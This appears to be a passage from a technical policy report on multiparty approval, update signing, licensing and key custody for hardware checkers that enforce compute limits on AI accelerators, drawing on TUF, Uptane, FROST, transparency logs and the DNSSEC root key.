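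The blocs don't need all four roles. If a single manifest covers both the firmware and the rule set, the device can't combine mismatched versions of them, so the manifest can fill both the targets and snapshot roles. A separate root role is more useful because the blocs could keep one set of keys for the list of approvers and another for ordinary updates.

This separation would also help against a fast-forward attack, in which thieves of the update keys sign a manifest with the highest possible sequence number. The checker would then reject every later update as old, so its rules could never change again. TUF clients delete their stored version numbers for the timestamp and snapshot files after stolen keys for those files are replaced. The checker cannot do this because its number must never fall, but that number could have two parts, the number of the approver list followed by the number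 of the update. Update 1 under list 2 would then count as newer than any update under list 1, and the blocs would recover by signing a new list with their root keys.

TUF's timestamp does not suit an isolated checker, because if it expired every day, someone would have to carry in a new one every day. An install-by date cannot replace the timestamp, because it only stops the checker from accepting an old manifest and doesn't show that a newer one exists. For that, the blocs would need an update lifetime or the epoch IDs mentioned earlier.

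### Uptane and devices with few resources

*Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016) adapts TUF to cars, which contain dozens of small computers, many with little memory and no reliable clock. It adds a director role, which looks up the computers in a particular car and signs instructions for each one, tied to its serial number. A second repository contains signed descriptions of all available software. A computer that performs full verification installs a file only if the director's instructions match the repository's description, so an attacker needs the keys of both.

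The carmaker's director can give each car different software. The blocs should instead sign one manifest for all checkers of a given model, because tailoring updates to individual checkers would make it easy to send a special rule set to one company's checkers.

Three other features of Uptane would help, though:

- Spare storage: a computer keeps its working software until it has checked the new version. It needs room for two complete copies, or for one copy and the changes.
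- Signed time: a time server tells the computers how late it is, so that they can recognise expired files. A checker with its own protected clock could do without one.
- Version reports: every computer signs a statement of what it has installed. The carmaker can then see whether an update reached only part of a car.

The third problem also exists in a data centre. Suppose a company updates 19,000 of its 20,000 checkers and leaves the other 1,000 on the old limit of 10^26 operations. If a run reaches the new limit of 10^25, the company could try to finish it on those 1,000. Checkers should therefore compare rule-set versions when they form a cluster and refuse to connect to any checker running an older version. The manifest could set a short transition period so that operators don't have to stop a whole site at once.

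Uptane also saves work by letting weaker computers check only the director's signature, while one main computer downloads and fully verifies everything. Kuppusamy and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the main computer and has the director's keys can make the weaker ones accept any software. For the checkers, a server that belongs to the company under supervision plays the main computer's role, so every checker should perform the full verification itself.

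A checker would have enough computing power to verify several signatures. *CASU* (2022) describes the cryptography of TUF and Uptane as too heavy for very small devices, but those devices are far weaker than the processor that Petrie and Aarne have in mind. Memory for keys may be scarcer. Medam and Bruce (2026), in *Automotive HSMs*, describe car security modules with a fixed number of key slots and little secure memory. The checker can avoid this limit by storing only a 32-byte hash of the approver list and receiving the list itself with each update.

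*ASSURED* (Asokan, Nyman and colleagues, 2018) raises two further objections to TUF and Uptane. Both systems require the maker to contact a device directly to set conditions for it, which doesn't work if updates arrive by broadcast or through third parties. Neither system proves that the device installed the update correctly. In the *ASSURED* design, a signed authorisation containing the conditions travels with the file, and the device returns an attestation after installation. The design also lets a local controller decide when a device may update. A data-centre operator would want the same right, to avoid interrupting a training run. To keep the rules enforceable, the operator could choose the time only within a period set by the blocs.

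A correct update also complicates attestation, because it changes the device's measurements just as tampering does. According to *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021), TUF doesn't handle this case. The blocs would need to give their verifiers the hashes of the new firmware and rule set before the first checker restarts, or correctly updated devices would fail attestation.

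### Separate signatures or one joint signature

In the designs described so far, each approver adds its own signature to the manifest. A threshold signature scheme instead produces a single signature, which at least k of the n members must create together. The best-known such scheme is FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg introduced in 2020.

FROST divides one secret key s into shares. For k = 2, the shares are points on a straight line f(x) = s + tx, where t is a random number. Bloc A receives f(1), B receives f(2) and C receives f(3). One point reveals nothing about where the line crosses zero, but two points determine it. For A and B,

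s = 2f(1) − f(2).

The blocs never carry out this calculation, because anyone who saw the result, s, could sign alone. A signature in this family contains a number z = r + cs, where r is a fresh random number and c is a hash that depends on the manifest. A contributes r₁ + 2c·f(1) and B contributes r₂ − c·f(2). These add up to (r₁ + r₂) + cs, which is the z of a valid signature that neither could have produced alone. The full scheme adds values that prevent forgeries when several signings run at the same time. The checker tests the signature against one public key, as it would a single signer's.

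The joint signature takes 64 bytes, however many members contribute, while three separate signatures of a comparable type take 192 bytes. The difference hardly matters for an update, which also contains the firmware. A joint signature would save more space with signatures that resist quantum computers, which take several kilobytes each, but FROST doesn't produce signatures of that kind.

The joint signature also hides who signed. Everyone can see that at least two blocs approved the new limit, but not whether C was one of them. This may be an advantage for a company that protects its own key, but governments will want to know who approved a rule. With separate signatures, the manifest shows which blocs signed.

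With FROST, the blocs can change members without giving the checkers a new public key. They issue new shares of the same secret, including one for a new member D. But the old shares keep working unless their owners delete them. If the group expels C, and B secretly kept its old share, B and C can still sign valid updates together. With separate keys, C's signature no longer counts on any device that has the new list.

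Separate signatures also make it easier to use different thresholds. The checker can require two signatures for a new limit and three for new firmware, using the same keys. FROST would need a different shared secret for each threshold. FROST signers also have to exchange messages in two rounds, whereas an official with a separate key can sign alone on a machine that is never online. For three or four blocs, separate signatures are the better choice.

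### From three approvers to four

Bloc D now wants to join. The current list contains the keys of A, B and C and requires two signatures. The new list adds D's key and requires three.

Petrie and Aarne allow an update to change the rules for accepting later updates, and under their algorithm two signatures from the old group would be enough for this change. TUF is stricter, because a new list of keys needs enough signatures under both the old list and the new one. This stops a group from accidentally installing a list that nobody can use, for example because the new keys contain an error. The table shows what happens with different signers.

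| Who signs the new list | Counted under the old list (2 needed) | Counted under the new list (3 needed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 2 | Rejected |
| A and D | 1 | 2 | Rejected |
| A, B and D | 2 | 3 | Accepted |
| A, B and C | 3 | 3 | Accepted |

In the third case, A and B admit D against C's wishes. In the last case, the list is valid although D never signed it, so nobody has confirmed that D can use its key. If D cannot, A, B and C must all agree on every future update to reach three signatures. The blocs should also require a signature on the list from every new key.

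The checker processes the new list like any other update, then stores its hash and number. If it was offline for several changes, it can't skip to the latest list because it doesn't have the keys needed to verify it. It must process each list in order, and TUF requires the numbers to rise by exactly one. The lists are small. With ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant signature scheme, a list with four keys and three signatures takes about 24 kilobytes at the highest security level.

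Old keys remain dangerous during this catch-up. A checker that still has list 1 will accept a false list 2 from anyone who has stolen two of the original keys and made enough new ones, even if the blocs stopped using the original keys years ago. The blocs therefore have to destroy the old keys or guard them for as long as any device might depend on them.

Approvers also need to replace their own keys without changing the membership. *Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)*, a proposed addition to TUF, lets a group of signers replace its keys by signing the change with a threshold of the old keys, without approval from whoever appointed the group. Bloc A could then renew its keys even if B and C refused to cooperate. A thief with enough of A's keys could also replace them, so the proposal is better for routine replacement than for recovery from theft.

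Such changes are hard to make even when a single company is in charge. Microsoft planned to stop using a root key of its update service for connected devices in August 2025. After customers gave feedback about the impact, it postponed the change to give them more time to prepare.

### Transparency logs

If an update needs only two signatures (k = 2), A and B could secretly sign a rule set that disables training and deliver it only to C's data centres. Every signature would be valid, so the owner would have no guarantee that any restriction follows from a public policy unless the checkers also require evidence of publication.

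A transparency log, which is a public list whose operator can only add entries, can provide this evidence. The largest such system, Certificate Transparency, publicly records the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections, as *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) explains. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject most certificates without evidence of logging. Google also keeps a log of the factory software for its Pixel phones. Owners can check whether their phone's software is in the log, but the phone doesn't require an update to be in the log before installing it.

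These logs use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. For four manifests with hashes h₁ to h₄, the operator computes

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄) and root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄),

where H is the hash function. It then signs the root and the number of entries. To prove that the third manifest is in the log, it sends h₄ and h₁₂. The checker computes h₃ from the manifest itself, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ and compares the result with the signed root. This is an inclusion proof. It needs only one hash for each level of the tree, so a log of a million entries requires 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

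A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to the public and the other to C's checkers. Independent witnesses make this harder. Each witness stores the last root it saw and, before signing a new one, requires a similar short proof that the new log contains all the old entries in the same order. The checker accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it, so an operator with two logs would have to persuade that many witnesses to sign the secret log's root.

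*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) describes an efficient way to collect signatures from many witnesses, and argues that this makes stolen keys much less valuable because the thief cannot use them in secret. Witness cosigning also eases a problem that Petrie and Aarne mention. A bloc can easily prove that it signed an update by showing the signature, but to prove that it did not sign one, it would need evidence from every device that contains its private key. If checkers ignore anything missing from the log, an unpublished signature has no effect, so there is less need to prove that it doesn't exist.

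If blocs A, B and C each run one witness and the log needs only two witness signatures, A and B can approve the secret update and also witness the secret log. If the log needs all three signatures, C can block every update by refusing to sign. Witnesses outside the blocs, such as universities or neutral states, would avoid both problems, as long as A and B can't pressure them.

An offline checker can use files on a memory stick to verify the inclusion proof, the witnesses' signatures, and a proof that the new log extends the log from its last update. It cannot tell whether the log has grown since someone copied the files, or whether anyone has read the entry. The bloc that might be harmed has to watch the log and object. To give it time, the rule set could make checkers wait a fixed period, such as two weeks, after the date of the witnesses' signatures before installing the update. Urgent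 security fixes would need a shorter period, which A and B could misuse by declaring their update urgent.

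## Who can pass, block or delay an update

In the examples so far, any two of the three blocs could change the rules. C might never accept that, because A and B could then lower the limit against its wishes. Aarne and Petrie start from a stricter arrangement with three parts:

- All approvers must sign a new rule set, so nobody can impose a rule on a bloc that objects to it.
- Every update expires, for example after three months, and a checker with expired firmware blocks its accelerator. Owners therefore can't keep the old rules forever by refusing to install the new ones.
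- A fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current update. If the blocs can't agree on new rules, their chips keep working under the old ones.

Without extensions, a single refusal would eventually switch off every accelerator under the agreement.

Each update specifies its own lifetime, so the approvers can adjust it with each release. Aarne and Petrie suggest about one month for the earliest versions, in case they contain serious bugs, and longer lifetimes once the firmware is stable. If AI develops so fast that the rules need frequent changes, the approvers can shorten the lifetimes again.

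### How many refusals block a rule

If an update needs signatures from k of n approvers, any n−k+1 of them can block it by refusing to sign. For example, if seven of ten approvers have to sign, three refusals still leave seven signatures, so it takes four to block the update. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n−k, which is one too low.

| Approvers | Signatures needed | Refusals that block a new rule |
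|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 |

The same arithmetic applies if some approvers have more votes than others. Suppose A has four votes, B and C have three each, and a new rule needs seven. A can block any rule alone, because B and C have only six votes together. Neither B nor C can, because A and the other one have seven.

### Who gains from a veto

Unanimity protects each bloc from rules that serve the others' political goals, but it also means the blocs can tighten a rule only when the least worried bloc agrees. A larger group is more likely to include a government that sees little danger, and takes longer to reach agreement.

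The most cautious bloc decides whether a rule is loosened. But a long deadlock still mostly helps the bloc that wants to move faster, because a fixed limit on training gets weaker as methods improve.

If two signatures are enough, states A and B could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly state C uses, perhaps to force C to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. But a supermajority rule could let states restrain one that is becoming too powerful. They might agree to such a rule if none of them knows which state will need restraining.

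Smaller states have little reason to join if they get no say. They could act together as one approver, or hold a few votes each in a weighted system. Even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

A veto is most dangerous when the bloc holding it can already bypass its own checkers. If B could do this, it could refuse to sign any update and wait for the firmware in A and C to expire. Their accelerators would stop while B's kept running. If A and C can extend the old firmware without B, they avoid the shutdown but remain bound by the old limit, because lifting it takes all three signatures. A two-of-three rule would let them lift it, but would also let any two blocs overrule the third.

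Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to estimate when cheating pays. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, breaking the agreement first pays only if

1.5 × 0.9 × p > 1,

where p is the chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The cheat would need odds of at least 74%. Aarne and Petrie think this is unlikely if the other side notices quickly and responds. B's odds would be much better if it could also keep its rivals' chips restricted or switched off. The result depends heavily on how much a state values winning. If winning is worth 2, odds of 56% are enough.

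Approvers may also be unable to sign. Ansari lists an unresponsive signatory among the open problems of multiparty control, along with who chooses the signatories. If every bloc must sign and B loses its key, the blocs can't pass new rules. They also can't replace B's key if changing the list of approvers requires every bloc's signature.

### Extending the old rules

Extensions create an opportunity to cheat. Suppose that all three blocs sign the new limit of 10^25 operations, but A also secretly signs an extension of the old rule set, which allows 10^26. If an extension needs only one signature, A can keep some of its data centres on the old rules, because the checkers there cannot detect that a new rule set exists.

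Requiring more signatures makes it harder for an update and a conflicting extension to both be approved. If the update has k signatures and the extension has e, at least k+e−n approvers must have signed both, because there are only n approvers. But the more signatures an extension needs, the fewer approvers it takes to block one. The table shows this trade-off for three approving blocs that require unanimity for new rules (n = 3, k = 3).

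| Signatures needed for an extension (e) | Blocs that must sign both documents to cheat | Blocs that can force a shutdown by refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

If only one signature is required (e = 1), A can cheat alone. If all three are required (e = 3), A can hold up the whole system by refusing to sign anything until the others meet its demands. With e = 2, no bloc can do either alone, but two can still act together against the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this kind of leverage, because a group could use it to demand more safety or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

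The two numbers in each row add up to 4. In general they add up to k+1, as long as an extension needs no more signatures than an update. For a given k, anything that makes secret double-signing harder therefore makes hostage-taking easier. A higher k can make both harder, but it also makes new rules easier to block.

Databases that store copies on several machines have a similar problem. *Flexible Paxos* (Howard, Malkhi and Spiegelman, 2016) shows that two kinds of decision stay consistent if the groups that make them always overlap. With ten machines, three can approve routine entries if replacing a failed leader takes eight. This result covers machines that may fail, but not machines that lie. A government could deliberately sign two conflicting documents, so the overlap has to be larger than the number of approvers who might cheat.

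The scheme can withstand one cheating bloc only if any group that can sign an update shares at least two blocs with any group that can sign an extension. With three blocs, if no single bloc may force a shutdown, this means requiring three signatures for updates (k = 3) and two for extensions (e = 2), so every bloc has a veto over new rules. If bloc D joins, the four blocs could require three signatures for both. The overlap would still be two (3 + 3 − 4), and no single bloc could block a rule, force a shutdown or double-sign successfully.

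Even an extension made in good faith can let companies delay adopting new rules. Suppose the blocs fail to agree in March and extend the old rules until the end of June, then reach an agreement in April. A company can then stay on the old rules for two more months. The blocs should therefore keep extensions short, perhaps two weeks at a time.

### Exposing a secret signature

Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key in a secure device, possibly a checker itself, that puts a serial number on everything it signs. Computer scientists have already developed counters that can supply these numbers. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) describes a component that adds one to its counter for each message and signs the message together with the new number. *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (2021) describes a similar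 design, TrInc, which guarantees that no two messages have the same number.

Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research, but the scheme might work like this. A's device signs the new rule set as number 41 and the secret extension as number 42. A checker that last received number 40 from A refuses number 42 until it has received number 41, which reveals the new rules. If A signs the extension first, the extension is number 41 and the new rule set is number 42. B and C then notice the gap and ask to see number 41 before they accept the new rule set.

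Reliable signing devices could make the veto unnecessary. A group normally needs 3f+1 members to withstand f cheats, but Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) point out in *TriHaRd* that 2f+1 are enough if secure hardware prevents members from telling different people different things. With one cheat, the group would need three members instead of four, so A, B and C could require two signatures for updates and two for extensions. This fails if A has a copy of its key outside the device, or if the counter restarts from zero after a power cut.

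Attestation combined with rollback protection is another way to find double-signing. But A could claim that some of its chips were lost in transit and run them in a secret data centre. Operating licences could help if each chip needs its own licence and A can prove that it hasn't issued any for the chips it says were lost. Petrie and colleagues consider it hard to prove that a licence doesn't exist. Serial numbers might make this easier, because A could show the complete sequence of documents it has signed. A public log of all extensions would also help, provided that checkers reject any extension that isn't in the log.

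### Expiry and operating licences

Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable way to shut off an accelerator that breaks the rules is to make it depend on a permission that expires unless somebody renews it. The accelerator's owner controls which messages reach it, so the owner could block a "stop" signal from the approvers.

If that permission is the firmware's own lifetime, new rules can take effect slowly. Suppose a company installs firmware with a three-month lifetime, and the blocs lower the limit the next day. At the speeds given earlier, 20,000 accelerators reach 10^26 operations in about a month, so the company could complete three runs of that size under the old limit before its firmware expires.

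Petrie and Aarne describe a faster method, in which the accelerator also needs a regularly renewed licence that contains the lowest permitted firmware version. If the new rule set is version 8, the next licence requires version 8, and checkers that still have version 7 stop their accelerators until the owner updates them. With weekly licences, a company could delay the new limit by at most a week, even if the firmware is valid for months.

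As with extensions, the blocs have to decide how many of them must sign a licence. If one signature is enough, A can keep issuing licences for version 7. If all three have to sign, any bloc can shut down the others' chips by refusing. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so that all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped working. This protects owners well, but A could always keep its own companies supplied with licences.

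*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for an expired licence either to shut the chip down or to reduce its capacity. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which the GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance.

The blocs could also do without forced updates and instead threaten to retaliate against anyone who doesn't attest to running the latest version. But a state could wait until all the others had installed a stricter rule set, and for a while it would be the only one able to break the new rules. Firmware that expires on the same date everywhere would end this advantage.

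### Clocks and cycle counters

The checker must detect when a permission has expired. It can compare the expiry date with a protected clock or measure how much the accelerator has been used. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives the example of a licence for 10^15 clock cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

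A cycle counter doesn't need the date, but it lets owners save up permission. A company could leave half of its accelerators idle for three months and then use them under the old rules. Each of Petrie's licences is for one chip and is numbered higher than the last, so the company can't use it twice, but it could stockpile unused licences. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its previous licences before they issue more.

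*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) uses random numbers to prevent licences from being stockpiled. The chip starts with an allowance of zero and generates a new random number for every licence request. The authoriser signs a licence for that number. The licence raises the allowance, and each operation then lowers it. This doesn't work behind a data diode that only lets data in, because the chip has to send the random number to the authoriser.

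| Method | Works if data can only enter the site | How an owner could gain time |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date and protected clock | Yes | Slowing or stopping the clock |
| Usage allowance with numbered licences | Yes | Storing licences, leaving chips idle |
| Usage allowance for a fresh random number | No | Leaving activated chips idle |

A protected clock is hard to build. In Intel's SGX, the time source is outside the protected area, so whoever controls the operating system can shift the clock or change its speed. Bettinger and colleagues list bypassing expiry dates as one consequence. They also cite a finding that an attacker can misconfigure the clock in a TPM, a separate security chip, to run up to 32.5% too fast or too slow. At the slowest setting, a 90-day lifetime would last 133 days.

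*T-Lease* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) makes the problem easier by measuring only elapsed time. Its software relies on the processor's timer while a program runs without interruption, and checks the timer again after each interruption, when the operating system could have changed it. This is enough for many time-limited permissions, but a checker that measured only running time would let an owner switch off an accelerator for a year and then continue under last year's rules.

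In *TriHaRd*, machines compare their clocks with one another and with an outside time server. The permitted drift is 15 microseconds per second, which would add up to only about two minutes over 90 days without correction. But the method works only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the machines, so it fails against a company that controls every server in its own data centre. A checker therefore needs its own clock and power supply inside the secure enclosure.

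The clock also mustn't run ahead. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025) found in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* that one compromised machine in Triad, an earlier system of this kind, could push the clocks of honest machines arbitrarily far into the future. A saboteur could use such a flaw to make valid firmware expire across a whole data centre.

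### Three months or ten minutes

Dalrymple wants the rules to be updatable far more often than every three months, perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI catastrophe. Approvers would broadcast the signed rules, which would enter isolated sites through a data diode.

| Renewal interval | Renewals a year | Longest delay by an unwilling owner | Time to repair a failed connection |
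|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4 | Three months | Up to three months |
| One week | 52 | One week | Up to a week |
| Ten minutes | 52,560 | Ten minutes | Ten minutes at most |

A fast broadcast only helps against an unwilling owner if the chip's operating licence expires equally quickly. Otherwise the owner can disconnect the receiver and keep using the chip until the licence runs out. Under The Update Framework, an attacker who controls the connection can always block updates, and the framework only requires the device to notice.

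But if permission lasts just ten minutes, a broken antenna could stop an entire data centre. For his own licences, Petrie recommends a period of days, which would leave time to switch to a satellite link or carry the files in on a storage device. Frequent renewals also burden operators, so Petrie and Aarne suggest automating them through data diodes.

Ten-minute updates would also be difficult for the approvers. Three governments cannot review new firmware in ten minutes, so they would have to agree on emergency measures in advance, such as a lower limit already in the firmware that only needs activating. They would also have to skip any public waiting period. A checker that blew one of 64 fuses for each update would run out in less than 11 hours, so it would need a rewritable version counter.

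The blocs could combine firmware that expires after three months with weekly licences and an emergency broadcast. Cooperative owners would receive an emergency rule within minutes, while others could delay it for a week at most.

### Accepting the veto

Aarne and Petrie also consider letting any approver stop the whole industry. Advanced AI could affect everyone, possibly humanity's survival, so one could argue that developing it should require the consent of all major powers.

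A veto would be easier to accept if it applied only to research and development. When the blocs disagreed, the chips that train new models would stop, while those that serve hospitals, banks and other customers would continue under a restricted rule set. The checkers would have to prevent anyone from using the chips still running for development, which requires a reliable way to tell training from ordinary use.

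This arrangement still favours a bloc that can secretly bypass its checkers, because it could veto everyone else's research and continue its own. Ansari also expects many states to reject any system that lets a foreign power disable their chips. Several authors have proposed sharing that power among independent governments, but Ansari says nobody has worked out the details.

### A baseline that nobody can revoke

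A baseline rule set would limit how much any approver can take away. The checker returns to it when its firmware or licence expires. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because it guarantees every owner certain kinds of computing. Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds of permission it could contain:

- Small clusters could run anything, as long as the checkers confirm that the connection to the outside is too slow for the cluster to join a larger one.
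- Larger clusters could run specific workloads that authorities have signed as safe, such as a particular model with its safeguards.

If the baseline allowed most ordinary uses, the blocs might not need extensions, since an expired rule set would no longer be a disaster. Majority voting would also be less threatening, because a bloc that disliked a new rule could fall back on the baseline. But major states would probably still refuse to give up frontier research indefinitely.

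The baseline is hard to set because a generous one undermines the rules and a strict one protects hardly anyone. It also has to suit future technology, because the approvers can't force owners to replace it, even to fix a flaw. A server with eight H100s would take about 20 years to reach 10^25 operations, so a baseline that allowed one server might look safe. But a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs would take only 46 days, so allowing "one rack" would already be too generous.

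A limit on the cluster's speed would solve that problem, but not the one posed by better training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about six a year. If that continues, in five years the eight H100s could match a model trained today with 10^25 operations after less than a day of training. Aarne and Petrie suggest allowing roughly as much computing power as malicious actors could obtain anyway, for example from consumer chips.

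Permanently approving a particular model is also risky, because people may discover dangerous uses for it years later. A state that could approve models on its own could exempt itself from the common rules. Petrie and Aarne mention a simpler baseline that allows everything at reduced speed, but they consider a baseline too difficult for early versions.

### Ratchets and limits on future rules

A ratchet would allow rules to become looser but never stricter. The easiest way to build one is to make updates voluntary, since owners will install only those that benefit them. Owners would never have to fear a later rule that forced their chips to report to a government. But the blocs couldn't lower their limit from 10^26 to 10^25 or force anyone to fix a security flaw.

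A ratchet is more useful if the rules start out very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major accident that convinces governments that AI is dangerous but leaves them unsure how dangerous. The governments pause frontier research and ban all computations above a moderate size on the new chips, then gradually add exceptions for work they know is safe. The restricted chips go first to data centres that only run approved models, and are used for research later.

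Owners might still install some updates that add restrictions. For example, a developer's checkers could withhold an advanced model from any device without the newest safeguards, so anyone who wanted the model would have to update. Over time, though, the original threshold could become too permissive, and the ratchet would prevent the blocs from lowering it.

Dalrymple wants approvers to be able to rule out certain future policies permanently. For instance, the blocs could promise that no update will ever reduce the limit below 10^24 operations. A checker can easily compare a proposed limit with that number, but the promise can be broken if a later update can replace the code that makes the comparison. That code has to be in a bottom layer that nobody can change and be correct from the start.

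Most promises that owners would want are harder to express. Petrie and colleagues point out that the bottom layer would need a formal language for rules, with precise definitions of terms such as "backdoor" or "phoning home". The language has to be flexible enough for rules nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough to analyse. A promise not to disadvantage any state is especially difficult, because a rule against chips with a certain kind of memory may look neutral even if only C uses such chips. Governments may also be unwilling to restrict their own future power.

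Petrie and colleagues therefore think that early devices can best protect owners by having no forced updates. The devices would verify what their owners have done, and might also support binding commitments, in which an owner accepts a rule for a fixed period and can't remove it early. A, B and C could each commit their accelerators to the limit of 10^26 for six months and promise to renew two months before the end. If B failed to renew, A and C would have two months' warning. So that no bloc has to commit all its chips first, the blocs could take turns adding a small share at a time.

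## Creating, storing and replacing the keys

Whoever holds enough private keys controls the checkers, whatever the agreement says. The blocs would have to guard five kinds:

| Key | Who holds it | Working life | What a thief could do | What its loss would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver root key | Each bloc, offline in a vault | Years | Supply one vote for a new list of approvers | The bloc needs help to replace its other keys |
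| Update key | Each bloc, in an offline signing device | One to three years | Supply one vote for new rules | The bloc cannot vote |
| Licence key | Each bloc, in a device used every week | Months | Help keep outdated firmware running | The other blocs have to issue the licences |
| Device identity key | Each checker, inside the chip | As long as the chip | Sign false certificates in that device's name | The device cannot prove what it runs |
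| Session key | The checkers in one cluster | One training run | Read and forge one accelerator's traffic | The run has to restart |

The licence key is the easiest of a bloc's keys to steal because staff use it every week. If a licence needs only one signature, someone who steals this key could keep the old limit of 10^26 operations in force by signing licences alone.

Checkers erase their session keys after a run, but a spy could record the encrypted traffic, including the message that delivered a session key. If somebody years later breaks the public-key method that protected that message, the spy can recover the key and decrypt the data. The method therefore has to stay secure for as long as the model is worth stealing.

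### The internet's root key

The best working precedent for shared custody is the root key of DNSSEC. When a computer looks up an internet name such as example.org, DNSSEC lets it check that nobody has forged the answer. Each level authenticates the keys of the level below, and the computers that do the checking, called resolvers, accept the root key without proof. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through its IANA department.

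The root key rarely signs anything. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* describes how staff and outside volunteers meet, usually four times a year, to sign a set of working keys, which then sign the root of the address system for three months.

The root key is stored at two sites in hardware security modules, devices that sign without releasing the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a module. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate PTI or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. According to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, each officer brings a physical key to a safe-deposit box containing credentials for the ceremony, watches the proceedings and reports back to the public. A ceremony can go ahead with four officers absent, but five could block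 it by refusing to take part.

In April 2020 and again in February 2021, IANA signed nine months of working keys at once to avoid frequent meetings during the pandemic. The blocs could also sign licences in advance, but a stock of signed licences would be worth stealing and would weaken the blocs' control over old firmware.

ICANN has replaced the root key only twice. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the dates for the latest replacement:

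| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | IANA generates the new key |
| 11 January 2025 | IANA publishes it, signed with the old key |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key takes over |
| 11 January 2027 | IANA plans to revoke the old key |
| 22 March 2027 | IANA plans to remove it from the root zone |

Resolvers that update their keys automatically wait 30 days before trusting a new one. If a thief stole the old key and used it to introduce a false one, the old key's owners would have those 30 days to notice. In July 2026, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send it data had adopted the new key. The switch went ahead as planned in October, although ICANN was investigating reports that it had affected some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry,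 JPRS.

IANA aims to replace the key every three years, but the last one served for eight. The pandemic and the hardware both caused delays. ICANN slides published by NOG.fi show that IANA generated a replacement in 2023 but abandoned it because the security modules had reached the end of their life. According to Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, the first replacement was also delayed, by a year, to October 2018. The blocs should therefore prepare each new key long before they need it.

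### When the key-holders are rivals

The DNSSEC officers share access to a single key, which one organisation keeps in its own buildings. Blocs A, B and C are unlikely to agree on whose territory should hold such a key, so each needs its own. Each bloc could still copy the ceremony. For example, bloc A could require three of five officials from different ministries to activate its signing device.

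This would protect A from a corrupt official, but it would not protect B and C from A's government, which could order all five officials to sign. DNSSEC avoids this problem by using officers who are independent of the operator. That solution does not fit here because an approver's officials are supposed to represent its government, so only the other blocs' signatures can restrain that government.

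Each bloc also has reason to care how well the others guard their keys. If changing the rules takes two signatures, A could change them alone by stealing B's key. B could invite observers from A and C to watch it generate the key and count the copies. But B may not trust signing devices made in A, and A has little reason to trust B's. Even if B generates the key honestly, the observers can't be sure that nobody makes another copy later.

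A resolver's operator wants the new root key, because lookups fail without it, and can install it by hand, whereas a company that prefers the old limit has reason to keep the new key from its checkers and controls which messages reach them. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) refers to procedures for restoring essential operations within 48 hours, including generating and publishing a key. The blocs might do this as quickly, but checkers would still accept the old key until they received the new list of approvers.

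### Giving each chip its own key

There are three ways to provide a checker with its identity key.

In the first method, a factory computer generates the key and loads it into the chip. Medam and Bruce describe this as typical for car security modules, which are then set never to release the key. The method is quick and doesn't require the chip to have a good source of random numbers, but the factory computer handles every key and could keep copies.

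In the second, the chip generates the key itself and outputs only the public half, which the blocs' observers record. The key is then secret only if nobody can predict the chip's random numbers. A dishonest maker could build in a generator whose output looks random but which the maker can predict, and observers who see only public keys would not detect this.

Honest mistakes can be just as serious. In 2017, researchers found that a code library in Infineon's security chips generated keys so poorly that an attacker could work out some private keys from the public ones. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. Estonia suspended their certificates and let holders switch to elliptic-curve keys through a remote update. It avoided replacing every card only because the cards already supported this second kind of cryptography.

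The third method uses a physically unclonable function, or PUF, which derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences. When ordinary memory powers on, for instance, each cell tends to start as 0 or 1 depending on small irregularities in its transistors. The pattern is different on every chip but nearly the same each time, and error correction removes the remaining variation. The chip can then recreate its key when needed, so it doesn't have to store the key while it is off.

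Petrie and Aarne suggest applying the same principle to the checker's enclosure. The key could depend on the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the wall, so drilling through the wall would destroy the key even if the device had no battery. They also describe several limits:

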